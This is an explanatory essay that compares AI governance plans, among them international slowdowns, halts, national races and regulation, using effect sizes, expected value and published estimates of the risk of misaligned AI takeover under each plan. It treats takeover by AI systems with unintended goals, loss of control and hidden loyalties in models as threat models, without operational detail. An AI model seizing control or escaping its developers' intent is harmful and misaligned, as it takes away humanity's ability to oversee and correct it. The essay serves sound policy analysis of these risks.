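# Using Quantitative Models to Compare AI Governance Strategies by the Size of Their Effects

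## What it means to compare AI governance strategies by their effects

AI governance consists of the laws, international agreements and company practices people use to try to steer the development of advanced AI. Much of the writing on it concerns misaligned takeover, in which AI systems with goals their developers did not intend gain lasting control over humanity. People who take this danger seriously disagree about how to prevent it. Some want the world to stop frontier development for decades, while others want the United States to develop advanced AI first. Policymakers and funders cannot support every plan at once, so it matters which plan would help most and by how much. Several authors now estimate how much each plan would change the probability of catastrophe.

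### The plans

In a verified international slowdown, the United States and China agree to hold AI progress to a chosen pace and inspect each other's computing facilities. The best-known version is Plan A, from AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the slowdown delays superintelligence (AI far better than humans at every cognitive task) from 2030 to 2040. *AI 2040* presents Plan A as a recommendation, not a prediction. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a post by a blogger who wrote some of the scenario's text, explains how the plan would work. The two governments would control the supply of new AI chips, track down the existing ones, and move nearly all of them into data centres that both sides audit. They would then raise a shared limit on AI capability at the same pace.

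An indefinite halt goes further by stopping work on more capable general-purpose AI until researchers know how to do it safely. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes banning training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a limit that some near-frontier models of 2025 had already exceeded, and restricting research on better algorithms. The ban might end once alignment research, the work of giving AI systems the goals their developers intend, had a years-long record of solving its problems, which could take decades.

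The two plans use mostly the same mechanisms and differ mainly in how long the deal would last. Astral Codex Ten warns that a long deal may collapse, as several arms-control treaties have, or that a hidden stock of chips may eventually be enough for a secret project. Training also takes less computation every year, until inspectors can no longer find everyone who could do it. Scher and colleagues share this last concern, citing a threefold yearly fall in the computation needed for a given capability, and it is their main reason for restricting research.

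In a national race for advantage, one government concentrates AI development, keeps the technology from its rivals and tries to reach superintelligence first. If it succeeds, it could then shut down competing projects. Barnett and Scher (2025) reconstruct this plan in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* from the writings of Leopold Aschenbrenner and of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and consider it reckless.

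Domestic regulation binds only the developers in one country, through licences, whistleblower protection or limits on the share of computing power a company may use for research. It can also be a first step towards regulation in other countries. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project wanted the United States to regulate first and then invite China to match it. He argued that Chinese progress largely builds on American progress, so slowing American progress would slow Chinese progress too.

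The leading company can also slow down voluntarily and spend its lead time (the months or years by which it is ahead) on safety work, but its competitors limit how long it can do this. Scher and colleagues guess that if the entire United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in around six months. An American company that paused alone would also have to worry about American rivals.

The remaining strategy is the near-full-speed race, in which companies keep going about as fast as they can and take the precautions that take little time. This is roughly what happens if nobody adopts a different strategy.

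### Four scenarios from MIRI

This list of six is only one way to divide the options. In May 2025, Barnett and Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, used four scenarios. In Off Switch and Halt, countries first build the legal and technical means to stop dangerous AI work everywhere, and later use them. The US National Project is the national race described above. In Light-Touch, private development continues with little government interference. In Threat of Sabotage, AI progress stays slow because each great power threatens to disrupt the other's projects, with no agreement needed. Threat of Sabotage has no counterpart among the six plans, and domestic regulation and a company's own slowdown have no separate scenarios. Martin, Bullock and Katzke compared three strategies in a 2024 analysis that Barnett and Scher name among the closest earlier work.

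Even the same people do not always use the same list of strategies. By November 2025, Barnett and Scher, now writing with the rest of their team, sorted the approaches into licensing, early help for defenders, a joint global project, racing ahead while slowing opponents, and preventing superintelligence. Anyone comparing two authors' figures for "regulation" therefore has to check which actions each author counted as regulation.

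Barnett and Scher rate their scenarios on four risks:

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of Sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

"Loss of control" is close in meaning to "misaligned takeover", another term used in this field. "Bad lock-in" means that the world gets stuck with harmful values or institutions, such as a stable global dictatorship.

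Ratings in words are enough to rank some of the strategies, but not all of them. Off Switch and Halt does at least as well as every rival in every column, so anyone who accepts the ratings must rank it first, however they weigh the risks. Threat of Sabotage ranks above the US National Project for the same reason. But Light-Touch is rated higher than Threat of Sabotage for loss of control and misuse and lower for war, so ranking those two requires knowing how much probability separates "mid" from "high". Barnett and Scher also rate each scenario as if it were already in place. They note that the halt is difficult to implement, but only in a separate column of drawbacks, which does not affect the four ratings.

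### Effect size, baseline and expected value

An effect size is the difference a plan makes to the probability of a stated outcome, in percentage points. If takeover has a 27% chance without a plan and a 13% chance with it, the effect size is 14 points. (One could also say that the plan halves the risk, which sounds larger and leaves out how much risk there was.)

The "without" half of that comparison is the baseline, meaning what would happen if nobody pursued the plan. The choice of baseline can change whether a plan appears to raise or lower a risk. Scher and colleagues concede that a government could abuse the chip tracking and the monitoring of researchers on which their halt depends. They still believe the halt lowers the risk of authoritarianism, because they compare it with the present course, in which a private company builds superintelligence and perhaps one to ten people control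 it. Compared with a world in which nobody builds superintelligence and nobody tracks chips, the halt raises the risk. According to an essay on the website Algorism, the postscript to *AI 2040* similarly says that critics should compare Plan A with real alternatives and not with a "hazy but pleasant fantasy".

A plan's effect also depends on facts that nobody yet knows, such as how hard alignment is. A credence is the probability a person assigns to a claim about such facts, and a state of the world is one way the facts might turn out. The word "scenario" is ambiguous because some papers use it for states and others for strategies. *The future of AI*, by the European think tank CFG, describes five scenarios that range from a new AI winter (a long stall in progress) to an intelligence explosion (AI systems rapidly improving AI). These are states of the world, and a government can test its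 policies against them. MIRI's four scenarios are mostly strategies, because they describe what governments do.

Expected value combines the two. For each state, multiply the credence in that state by how well the plan does there, and add up the results:

EV(plan) = Σ P(state) × value(plan, state), summed over all states.

The following example uses invented numbers and just two states. "Value" here is the chance that the world avoids misaligned takeover.

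| State | Credence | Baseline | Verified slowdown | Domestic regulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment is easy | 60% | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Alignment is hard | 40% | 40% | 75% | 50% |
| Expected value | | 73% | 87% | 77% |
| Effect size | | | +14 points | +4 points |

For the slowdown, 0.6 × 95 + 0.4 × 75 = 87. Neither plan has any effect in the world where alignment is easy, so the slowdown's 14-point gain comes entirely from the world where alignment is hard. It adds 35 points there, and that world has a credence of 40%.

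A strategy's value can include more than its effect on the risk of AI takeover. Scher and colleagues admit that the halt they propose would forgo useful AI capabilities, give up the American lead, risk leaking secrets to inspectors and cost industry money. A full calculation should include all of these effects, but someone must then decide how many percentage points of takeover risk a decade of delayed medicine is worth, which no forecast can determine.

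### Three probabilities that people run together

The table assumes that someone adopts the plan. The adoption probability is a separate quantity, which discussions of AI policy often confuse with the credence that alignment is hard and with the chance that the plan works once adopted.

In his interview, Kokotajlo discussed the state of the world, the plan's chance of adoption and its chance of success separately. He doubted that human researchers working alone could solve alignment in a decade. He and his co-authors gave Plan A, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of being adopted, and he put the risk of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even with the plan in force. His overall view was that we will not solve these problems in time. Much of that pessimism comes from the low chance that anyone adopts the plan, so it doesn't show that he thinks badly of the plan itself. He had already revised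 his adoption estimate by the time he discussed the plan on a podcast from Lawfare, a legal and national-security publication, but such a revision need not change anyone's view of what the plan would do if adopted.

Scher and colleagues make the same distinction when they call their agreement technically sufficient if implemented today but acknowledge that the political will for it does not exist. "No president would sign that" is an objection about adoption, so it doesn't change the 14 points in the table. "Alignment is too hard for a slowdown to help" is a claim about how the plan performs in the hard state, not about how likely that state is. A person can be sure that alignment is hard and still reject this claim. With the invented numbers, the slowdown helps only in the hard state.

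Accounting for the chance of adoption can reverse a ranking. Suppose the slowdown has a 10% chance of adoption and domestic regulation a 50% chance, and that a failed attempt leaves the baseline as it was. The slowdown then contributes 10% of 14 points, or 1.4, and regulation contributes 50% of 4, or 2. But a funder's money and effort change the probability of adoption only a little, and the funder should care about the size of that change. If a grant would raise the slowdown's chance from 10% to 12%, it would add 0.28 points. If the same grant would raise regulation's chance from 50% to 55%, it would add only 0.2, which puts the slowdown ahead again.

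Multiplying like this is safe only when adoption is equally likely in every state, which seems doubtful. In *AI 2040*, the American government acts after a run of alarming incidents, and such incidents are probably more common where alignment is hard. Suppose the slowdown's overall 10% chance of adoption averages a 4% chance in the easy world and a 19% chance in the hard one. Its contribution then rises from 1.4 points to about 2.7, because adoption is more likely in the world where the slowdown is useful.

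### Scoring a proposal against criteria

Another way to compare proposals is to score them against a list of criteria. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that scores the text of laws and policies out of 100 on five attributes: safety and security, national security, civil and human rights, antitrust, and industrial policy.

Each attribute has a rubric with weighted lines. In the safety and security rubric, testing and evaluation carries 25% of the weight and whistleblower protection 10%. The software splits a document into overlapping 200-word passages and uses a language model to turn each passage and rubric line into a list of numbers representing its meaning. It then measures how close each passage is to each line and keeps the closest match. The EU's AI Act scores about 61 on safety and security and about 53 on national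 security.

The tool's scores are a fairly good guide to what a document is about. Of the 91 policies the team used to develop the tool, 73 scored highest on the attribute under which the team had filed them. The scores were weakest as a guide for safety. The 20 documents filed under safety and security scored slightly higher, on average, for national security than for safety and security, because both rubrics cover cybersecurity.

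A high safety score does not estimate how much a bill would reduce risk. Carvão and colleagues state that they measure "alignment" (how closely a text matches a rubric, not the alignment of AI systems) rather than effectiveness. The tool cannot tell whether a provision promotes something, restricts it or grants an exemption from it. A bill that exempts developers from safety testing has to mention safety testing, so it could score as high as a bill that requires it. Because the software keeps only the closest match, one strong passage can also raise the score of a long document that barely covers the subject elsewhere.

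Even if the tool read every clause correctly, its scores would leave out most of the information needed to estimate a policy's effect size. Experts the team interviewed pointed out that a policy's results depend on funding and enforcement over several years, and one wanted an enforcement line in every rubric. Two laws with identical wording get identical scores, even if one has a well-staffed agency to enforce it and the other has none. The scores also have no baseline, so a rule that forces companies to change course can score the same as one that describes what they already do. A funder with several hundred bills to sift could reasonably use the tool to find those that deal with testing, but would then need other evidence to estimate what the tests would prevent.

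## How large the effects of different plans are estimated to be

Two sets of published estimates compare whole strategies by the risk of takeover under each. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, published his in October 2025. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project published his in July 2026 as "Comparing Possible Plans", a supplement to *AI 2040*. Greenblatt co-wrote *AI 2040* with five other people, so the two sets are not independent, and agreement between them is only weak evidence that they are right.

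### The lettered plans

*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) orders five plans by political will, meaning how much governments and companies would give up for safety, and by the lead time this would provide. Lifland used the same letters and added two plans. The description of his supplement here comes from *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), a Japanese consulting company's guide that summarises the supplement as it stood on 4 October 2026. The date matters because the AI Futures Project was still correcting its site in late September.

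| Plan | Greenblatt | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| A | Strong international cooperation provides ten years for safety work | A verified international deal slows AI progress and makes almost all AI research public |
| B | The US government secures one to three years of lead time | The United States sabotages Chinese AI projects and spends its longer lead on safety |
| C+ | No such plan | Domestic regulation slows AI by at least two months, without sabotage |
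| C | The leading company uses a lead of two to nine months for safety work | The leading company slows down by at least a month, without domestic regulation |
| D | A small team inside the company gets limited computing power for safety | Companies race at nearly full speed and spend at least 1% of their resources on safety |
| E | Almost nobody works on the problem | Companies spend less than 1% on safety |
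| S | No such plan | Countries halt frontier progress for at least a few years |

Lifland's Plan A corresponds to the verified slowdown, S to the indefinite halt, C+ to domestic regulation, C to the voluntary slowdown and D to the near-full-speed race. His Plan B is closest to the national race for advantage. Greenblatt's Plan B describes how much time the government obtains, while Lifland's describes an attack on a rival, so a person who likes one could easily reject the other.

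Greenblatt put the risk of takeover at 7% under Plan A, a decade-long international slowdown, and 75% under Plan E. *The current bottleneck is political will*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives his figure for Plan D as about 45% and describes that plan as roughly today's world, with perhaps ten people in each company trying to implement safety measures. On these figures, moving from Plan E to Plan D lowers the risk by about 30 percentage points, and moving from Plan D to Plan A lowers it by about 38.

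Greenblatt's plans partly describe how much other people care. A researcher at a company in a Plan D world cannot choose Plan A, because Plan A requires governments that want it. No single law or grant would produce the whole 38-point difference. This may be why Greenblatt rates Plan A the safest but concludes that most effort should go into Plans C and D.

### Lifland's figures and what they assume

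For each plan, Lifland estimated how likely the world is to avoid misaligned takeover and how likely it is to reach a "great future". He also estimated the length of takeoff, defined here as the time from AI that can automate coding to AI that could take over. The adoption odds are shown as the range of estimates from five authors: Lifland, Greenblatt, Daniel Kokotajlo, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean.

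| Plan | Takeoff | Avoids misaligned takeover | Great future | Adoption odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | about 6 years | 72% | 42% | 3–15% |
| B | about 2–3 years | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
| C+ | about 1.5 years | 45% | 25% | 8–25% |
| C | about 1.1 years | 40% | 20% | 10–20% |
| D | about 1 year | 25% | 10% | 25–50% |

These quantities are easy to confuse. The 42% is Lifland's estimate of the chance of a great future if somebody attempts Plan A, and the last column gives the chance that anybody attempts it. Hamamoto first reported the 42% as the team's estimate of Plan A's chance of success and later corrected this.

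Lifland's outcome figures assume that the attempt begins in early 2029. Hamamoto reports that Kokotajlo told a US Senate subcommittee in September 2026 that he saw about a 50% chance that AI research would be fully automated by the end of 2028. If he is right, a plan launched in early 2029 has about an even chance of starting after automation, when it would have less time to work. The 72% may be too high if that happens.

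The figures are also medians across the different ways that governments and companies might implement each plan, including bad ones. In the *AI 2040* story, according to Astral Codex Ten, America makes only good choices, while other countries behave naturally and sometimes try to thwart America. The chance that the story as written ends well should therefore be higher than 72%, although the team concedes in its FAQ that even a good implementation would carry significant existential risk.

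Using a median in the expected-value formula can also mislead, because the formula needs a mean. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a plan could go in five equally likely ways, which avoid takeover with chances of 20%, 60%, 72%, 80% and 85%. The median is 72%, but the overall chance of avoiding takeover is the mean, about 63%, which is lower because of the 20% case. If Plan A is easy to botch badly, its expected value will be lower than its median suggests. The same applies to the other plans, and the correction could be larger for some than for others.

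### Points, percentages and odds

The difference between Plan A and Plan D can look large or moderate depending on the measure. In Lifland's figures, the chance of avoiding takeover rises from 25% to 72%, a gain of 47 percentage points. Equivalently, the risk of takeover falls from 75% to 28%, a relative reduction of 63%.

Another way to compare the plans is by odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. The odds of takeover are 75/25, or 3 to 1, under Plan D and 28/72, or about 0.39 to 1, under Plan A. The odds are therefore about 7.7 times as high under Plan D as under Plan A.

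| Moving from Plan D to Plan A | Lifland | Greenblatt (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of takeover | 75% to 28% | 45% to 7% |
| Absolute cut | 47 points | 38 points |
| Relative cut | 63% | 84% |
| Ratio of the odds | 7.7 | 10.9 |

Lifland estimates a larger effect for Plan A than Greenblatt did in absolute terms, but a smaller one by relative risk reduction and the odds ratio. The rankings differ because Greenblatt started from a lower risk, so Plan A could remove at most 45 percentage points, and he expected it to remove nearly all of them.

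Percentage points are the right unit for choosing between plans, because expected value depends on the absolute change in probability. Relative cuts and odds ratios are more useful for applying an estimate to a different baseline. Someone who believes that Plan D carries a 10% risk cannot subtract 47 points from it, but could apply Lifland's relative cut of 63% and expect Plan A to remove about 6 points. Applying his odds ratio instead gives nearly 9 points. Both methods assume that Plan A is equally effective whether the baseline risk is high or low, which may be false. If the 10% consists mostly of cases where alignment is extraordinarily hard, extra time might not reduce it much.

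*The current bottleneck is political will* presents Greenblatt's estimate as a relative cut in risk of about 84%, and attributes most of it to political will. The essay also gives the risks before and after the cut, 45% and 7%, which make the absolute cut 38 percentage points. The relative figure alone would not show this, because a fall from 1% to 0.16% is also a cut of 84%.

### Plan D is not the only alternative to Plan A

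In Lifland's table, Plan A shows its largest gain when compared with Plan D. The gain is smaller over Plan B (22 points) and C+ (27 points). The proper baseline is a mixture of all the other plans.

In a rough calculation, Plan A's gain in the chance of avoiding takeover drops from 47 points to about 37 when the baseline is a weighted average of B, C+, C and D instead of the worst alternative. That average is about 35%, using the midpoint of each plan's range of adoption odds as its weight and leaving out the "Other" category. The weights come from five people and the outcome figures from one, so the 37 is not anybody's considered estimate. It does suggest that about a fifth of the headline gain comes from that choice of baseline.

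All five authors rate Plan D as the most likely path, though four of them think it probably won't happen. Larsen gives it a 50% chance, Kokotajlo and Dean each give it 30%, Greenblatt gives it 28% and Lifland gives it 25%.

The difference between Plans C and D is surprising, because Plan C lengthens takeoff by only about a tenth of a year but adds 15 percentage points to the chance of avoiding takeover. Plan A lengthens takeoff by about five years and adds 47 points. If the chance rose in proportion to the added time, Plan C would add only about one point.

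This may be partly because the months differ in value. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that slowdown time is an imperfect proxy for the reduction in takeover risk, because much depends on how people use it. In its main example, a month of alignment research with AI systems that are highly capable but still safe to use could produce more than a year without them. In Lifland's supplement, Plan A also includes far more safety work than Plan D, which the difference in years alone does not capture.

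There is some evidence about whether a leading company would fall under Plan C or Plan D, though only from a show of hands. According to Qubit's *Kánaán, világvége vagy totális diktatúra?* (2026), Kokotajlo questioned an audience of about a hundred people, roughly 40% of whom worked at frontier AI companies. He asked how far ahead the leading company would be when it fully automated its AI research, and how much of that lead it would give up for safety. The typical answer was that it would have a three-month lead and give up a third of it, or one month, which is the minimum for Lifland's Plan C. If the audience is right, a small change in one company's behaviour could determine which of two rows in the table applies, and those rows differ by 15 points. The risk presumably changes gradually, though, so a five-week slowdown would not be much safer than a three-week one.

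C+ may also be more effective than its own row shows. Lifland's 45% is for a country that follows domestic regulation as its actual plan, but Kokotajlo wants to use domestic regulation as a first step towards a deal with China. Suppose it had a made-up chance of one in five of leading to Plan A, and otherwise remained C+. Its chance of avoiding takeover would be 0.2 × 72% + 0.8 × 45%, or about 50%, level with Plan B. This assumes that starting Plan A late does not weaken it.

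### Avoiding takeover is not the same as a great future

Lifland's two outcome measures give nearly the same ranking, with Plan A first and Plan D last on both. But Plan B (sabotage) beats Plan C+ (regulation) by 5 points on avoiding takeover and only ties with it on reaching a great future, so someone who cares only about a great future has no reason in these figures to prefer sabotage.

The description of Plan B suggests why its advantage disappears. It describes a high risk of war and includes a story in which the plan merges the major American AI companies' staff, computing power and algorithms into one project that the president ultimately controls. Lifland may therefore expect Plan B to produce more futures in which humans keep control of AI but somebody uses it to fight a war or seize power. Hamamoto gives no such breakdown, so this is only a plausible reading.

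If every great future is one without a misaligned takeover, subtracting the chance of a great future from the chance of avoiding takeover gives the chance of a future that is neither taken over nor great. That chance is 30% for Plan A, 25% for B, 20% for both C+ and C, and 15% for D. It is highest under Plan A because Plan A prevents the most takeovers. Plan A's chance of avoiding takeover is 47 points higher than Plan D's, of which 32 points go to great futures and 15 to futures that fall short. If takeover is avoided, a great future is also more likely under Plan A (42 out of 72, or 58%) than under Plan D (10 out of 25, or 40%).

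Each measure leaves out a lot. The chance of avoiding takeover counts a stable dictatorship, or a nuclear war over AI, as a success so long as no misaligned AI took control. These omissions are serious by the authors' own standards, because they call Plan D atrocious not only for the risk of losing control of AI, but also because they fear that a president or chief executive would become a dictator and that other great powers would start a war when they realised what the United States was about to build. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo discusses five major problems with superintelligence, including loss of control and concentration of power.

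The chance of a great future accounts for war and dictatorship indirectly, because either would presumably prevent a great future. But it combines the two risks in one figure, so a reader who fears war more than dictatorship cannot adjust for that. It also does not distinguish extinction from a mildly disappointing future, since neither is great.

Neither measure accounts for the harm of waiting. A great future that begins in 2045 counts as much as one that begins in 2032, although many people alive in 2032 would not live to see the later one. The wait is expected to be comfortable, since in the scenario the economy grows by about 50% in 2032 alone, during the slowdown. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* argues more modestly that today's AI could support years of innovation and growth even if frontier development stopped. If so, delay does less harm than it first appears.

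Takeover is also different from extinction. Qubit reports that members of the team put the chance that misaligned AI causes human extinction at 10–30%. Lifland's figures imply at least a 28% risk of takeover under the safest plan in his table, and 75% under the plan the authors consider most likely. The two sets of estimates are consistent only if many takeovers would leave humans alive.

### The authors agree about Plan A and disagree about Plan D

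The individual authors' estimates of the chance of avoiding takeover range from 70% to 81% under Plan A, but from 10% (Kokotajlo) to 55% (Greenblatt) under Plan D. So they disagree about how much Plan A helps mostly because they disagree about how likely takeover is under Plan D.

Hamamoto names the authors at both ends of the Plan D range but gives only the range for Plan A. This is enough to bound the gap between A and D for two of them:

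| Author | Avoids takeover under D | Avoids takeover under A | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 10% | 70–81% | 60–71 points |
| Lifland (medians) | 25% | 72% | 47 points |
| Greenblatt | 55% | 70–81% | 15–26 points |

Larsen's and Dean's estimates for Plan D are somewhere between 10% and 55%, so their gaps could be from 15 to 71 points. Lifland's row comes from his main table, while the other two come from individual authors' views, which rest on looser assumptions. Even so, Kokotajlo's gap is at least twice as large as Greenblatt's, which suggests he thinks the plan matters far more, although they are co-authors who recommend the same one.

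Greenblatt's estimate of how much Plan A would reduce the risk compared with Plan D has also fallen, from 38 percentage points to no more than 26. In 2025 he put the risk under Plan A at 7%. The 2026 range implies a risk of at least 19% for every author, while his figure for Plan D is still 45%. He may have become more pessimistic about international slowdowns. But his 2025 plan offered ten years for safety work and the 2026 figures include botched attempts, so his view of a well-run slowdown may not have changed. For the same reason, comparing his old 7% with Lifland's 28% exaggerates their disagreement.

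For Plan C, Larsen and Kokotajlo put the risk of takeover at roughly 70%, Lifland and Dean at about 50%, Brendan Halstead (the sixth author) at about a third, and Greenblatt at about 20%. Moving from Plan D to Plan C raises the chance of avoiding takeover by about 20 points in Kokotajlo's estimate (from 10% to 30%) and about 25 in Greenblatt's (from 55% to 80%). They roughly agree about the value of a short slowdown by the leading company, but disagree about how much danger remains afterwards. Kokotajlo still expects Plan A to raise that chance by a further 40 points or more, while Greenblatt's 80% for Plan C is already near the top of the authors' range for Plan A.

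Greenblatt's estimates for Plan A and Plan C are probably based on different assumptions. Comparing them directly would make Plan A at most one percentage point better than Plan C, and perhaps worse, which is hard to believe given that he helped write the recommendation. The Plan C estimates accompany a particular story about how that plan would go, and Lifland's "about 50%" there does not match the 60% risk in his table. Subtracting one set of estimates from the other can show roughly where people disagree, but a difference of a few points is not meaningful.

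### The figures in Kokotajlo's interview

In his interview with Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo put the chance of Plan A's adoption at 5–20%, while the supplement gives 3–15%. Some of the difference is probably due to wording, since the interview figure covers Plan A "or something like it", whereas the supplement has separate rows for neighbouring plans such as C+. The authors may also have changed their minds, as Kokotajlo did before his Lawfare appearance. For most purposes the choice of range doesn't matter, because both are so wide. Multiplying the 47-point gain by the adoption odds gives 1.4 to 7 points using the supplement's range and 2.4 to 9.4 using the interview's.

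His figure of roughly 15% for total catastrophe under Plan A is harder to reconcile with the supplement, where every author puts the risk of takeover under the plan at 19% or more. His two answers are incompatible if "total catastrophe" means any misaligned takeover, but he may have meant something narrower, such as extinction, or have been imagining a competent implementation. Quoting the 15% as Plan A's takeover risk assumes the first interpretation and gives a risk only slightly more than half of Lifland's 28%.

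### How far to trust the numbers

Lifland calls his figures rough best guesses and says he is "very much not confident" in the precise estimates, but he is confident that Plan A is substantially better than Plans B to D. He says the recommendation does not depend on the details of the figures. This is reasonable, because the 5-point gap between B and C+ could disappear if he made the estimates again, but it would take a much larger error to close the 22-point gap between A and B.

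There is no record of past slowdowns to check the ranking against. The numbers summarise the judgment of a few people who have thought about these scenarios for a long time and have also talked to one another a great deal. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review on LessWrong, largely endorses the plan's advice but raises many small doubts about the predicted results and expects the plan to change when it is put into practice. In that case, the 72% would describe a plan that nobody carries out in quite that form.

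The most common objection is that Plan A will not happen. Semafor's columnist compares it to a fairy tale in which world leaders set aside politics and greed. The authors largely concede this by giving the plan a 3–15% chance of adoption, and the objection does not affect their other figures. The blogger thezvi, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, answers that people who think the plan is impossible should work on an alternative. This is a fair challenge, but it gives no reason to raise the estimated chance of adoption.

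A reader commenting on AI Futures Project's announcement doubts that American leaders will accept by 2028, as the scenario requires, both that superintelligence is coming and that it is inseparable from relations with China, because many politicians see these as unrelated subjects. The reader also thinks the government would be strongly tempted to take over the AI companies, and complains that the authors never consider this. Plan B does merge the companies into a project under the president, but combines the merger with sabotage. The table has no row for a government takeover followed by a deal with China, which the reader considers more realistic than a deal that leaves the companies in private hands.

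Other critics think the 72% is too high. The plan relies on "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each side builds data centres where its rival could destroy them, so a country that broke the deal would lose its own computing power. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* argues that this deters cheating only while both governments firmly believe that racing is too dangerous, and that belief may not last because presidents and public opinion change. Lifland's median already allows for implementations that go wrong, so this objection justifies lowering the 72% only to the extent that he has underestimated the problem.

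The plan calls for research to be public so that outsiders can raise the alarm about unsafe training and companies cannot easily build hidden loyalties into a model. One commenter on AI Futures Project's launch post points out that newly published techniques might make existing open-weight models (models that anyone can download and modify) dangerously capable. Another notes that nobody can take a discovery back once it is public. Openness could therefore reduce the risk of a secret seizure of power while increasing the risk of misuse, and the takeover column would capture neither effect well.

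The most widely reported criticism concerns the economics. Hamamoto describes a commentary by James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, who doubts that 50% growth in a single year is realistic outside science fiction. The authors reply that they are uncertain about the figures and confident only that AI will transform the economy. A much lower growth rate would not by itself change the 72%, since a treaty can slow AI in a slow-growing economy too. But lower growth would make the delay worse for people waiting for the benefits and leave less money to compensate those who lose their jobs.

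People who regard AI as a normal technology reject the 75% risk of takeover implied by Lifland's figure for Plan D, so they won't find the table persuasive. If the risk under Plan D is 2%, no plan can reduce it by more than 2 percentage points, and the downsides of a ten-year slowdown could easily outweigh that reduction.

The table gives no figures for the indefinite halt, even though the authors say it might be better than Plan A. Lifland lists it first among the plans that could compete with Plan A, and the authors consider even a well-executed Plan B significantly worse than either. They prefer Plan A mainly because they expect a shutdown deal to collapse eventually, with less alignment research completed by then. The estimates could also differ greatly between versions of the halt. Another commenter on the launch post objects that the authors' version lets chip factories keep expanding,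 so AI could advance much faster if the deal ended, possibly leaving the world worse off than without a halt. The commenter would instead shrink chip production and ban research into more efficient chips.

Larsen (2026), in *Plan A*, says that nobody has publicly worked through the rival proposals as scenarios in nearly as much depth, and that a plan is more likely to have hidden difficulties if nobody has done this. He wants to see detailed scenarios for these rivals. Those scenarios could lower the estimates for the rival plans by exposing problems, or raise them by finding better versions. Until they exist, the 47-point difference is between a plan that its authors spent a year improving and a race that they sketched mainly as a warning.

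## When a shift in credence outweighs a difference in effectiveness

Lifland's 47-point gap between Plan A and a near-full-speed race averages over his uncertainty about alignment. A person could agree with him about how well each plan would do if alignment were easy and if it were hard, but still get a much smaller gap because they think it is probably easy. Someone optimistic enough would choose the race. The choice changes at the break-even credence, where the two plans have equal expected value.

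### Finding the break-even credence

Take a cautious plan, such as a long halt, and a faster alternative, and assume that alignment is either hard or easy. Let p be the credence that it is hard. If it is hard, the cautious plan does better than the alternative by g percentage points. If it is easy, the cautious plan does worse by l points, because people wait longer for the benefits of AI and because a halt has dangers of its own. The cautious plan's expected advantage is

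advantage = pg − (1 − p)l

and this is zero when p equals

p* = l / (l + g).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the gain is 40 points and the loss is 4. The break-even credence is 4/44, or about 9%.

| Credence that alignment is hard | Advantage of the cautious plan |
|---|---|
| 5% | −1.8 points |
| 15% | +2.6 points |
| 30% | +9.2 points |
| 40% | +13.6 points |

Raising the credence in hard alignment from 5% to 15% reverses the choice of plan, while raising it from 30% to 40% does not. Both shifts add 4.4 points to the advantage, because a shift of d in the credence changes the advantage by d(g + l) wherever the shift starts. Two people who put the chance of hard alignment at 5% and 15% should therefore support different plans, but a disagreement between 30% and 80% gives people no reason to do so. The size of the advantage still matters to someone deciding how much money or political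 capital to spend on the plan.

Making the plan more effective also increases its advantage, but each extra point of effectiveness in the hard world adds only p points to the expected value, because the hard world may not be the real one. At a credence of 30%, the halt would have to become about 15 points more effective to match a ten-point shift in credence. At 90%, about 5 points would be enough. At 5%, it would need 88 points, which is impossible because it already gains 40 and no probability can rise by more than 100. So the more confident someone is that alignment is hard, the more the plan's design matters relative to an error in their credence.

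The same numbers can be used to estimate the value of research into whether alignment is hard. A person with 30% credence that it is hard supports the halt. If research proved that alignment was easy, that person would switch and save 4 points. Perfect research has a 70% chance of showing this, so it is worth 2.8 points. A study that could only move the person's credence between 30% and 40% would be worth nothing for this choice, because they would support the halt either way.

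The break-even credence depends only on the ratio of g to l, so doubling both leaves it unchanged. This is useful because few people can say how many percentage points a decade of delay is worth, but many would be willing to say that a takeover is ten or a thousand times as bad as the delay.

The break-even credence also depends on which two plans are being compared. In the invented example from the first section, the slowdown lost no points in the easy world, so it beat domestic regulation at any credence above zero. Suppose it loses 3 points there instead. It still gains 35 points over the baseline in the hard world, so the break-even credence against the baseline is 3/38, or about 8%. It gains only 25 points over regulation, so the break-even credence against regulation is 3/28, or about 11%. Someone with 9% credence in the hard world should prefer the slowdown to doing nothing, and regulation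 to the slowdown.

### Does a modest chance of hard alignment favour a moratorium?

Martin, Bullock and Katzke's 2024 analysis compares a global moratorium with two alternatives. Under Cooperative Development, companies and governments keep building AI, regulate it and use it for defence, without anyone trying to dominate. Under Strategic Advantage, one country centralises development and tries to win the race. The analysis charts the preferable strategy for each combination of alignment difficulty and time left until transformative AI. Cooperative Development does best when alignment is easy and there is plenty of time. The moratorium does best when alignment is very hard, unless there is plenty of time.

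Each cell of the chart applies to a reader who knows how hard alignment is. One commenter replied that nobody knows this, and that a moratorium is better if there is even a modest probability that alignment is hard, because misalignment would be so much worse than a moratorium. The commenter made one exception, for people who believe a moratorium has a reasonable chance of permanently preventing friendly AI.

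The commenter is right that choosing the best plan for the most likely cell is a mistake. Under that rule, someone who is 80% confident that alignment is easy would choose Cooperative Development. But if the moratorium's gain when alignment is hard is ten times its loss when alignment is easy, the remaining 20% is more than twice the break-even credence, so the moratorium is the better choice.

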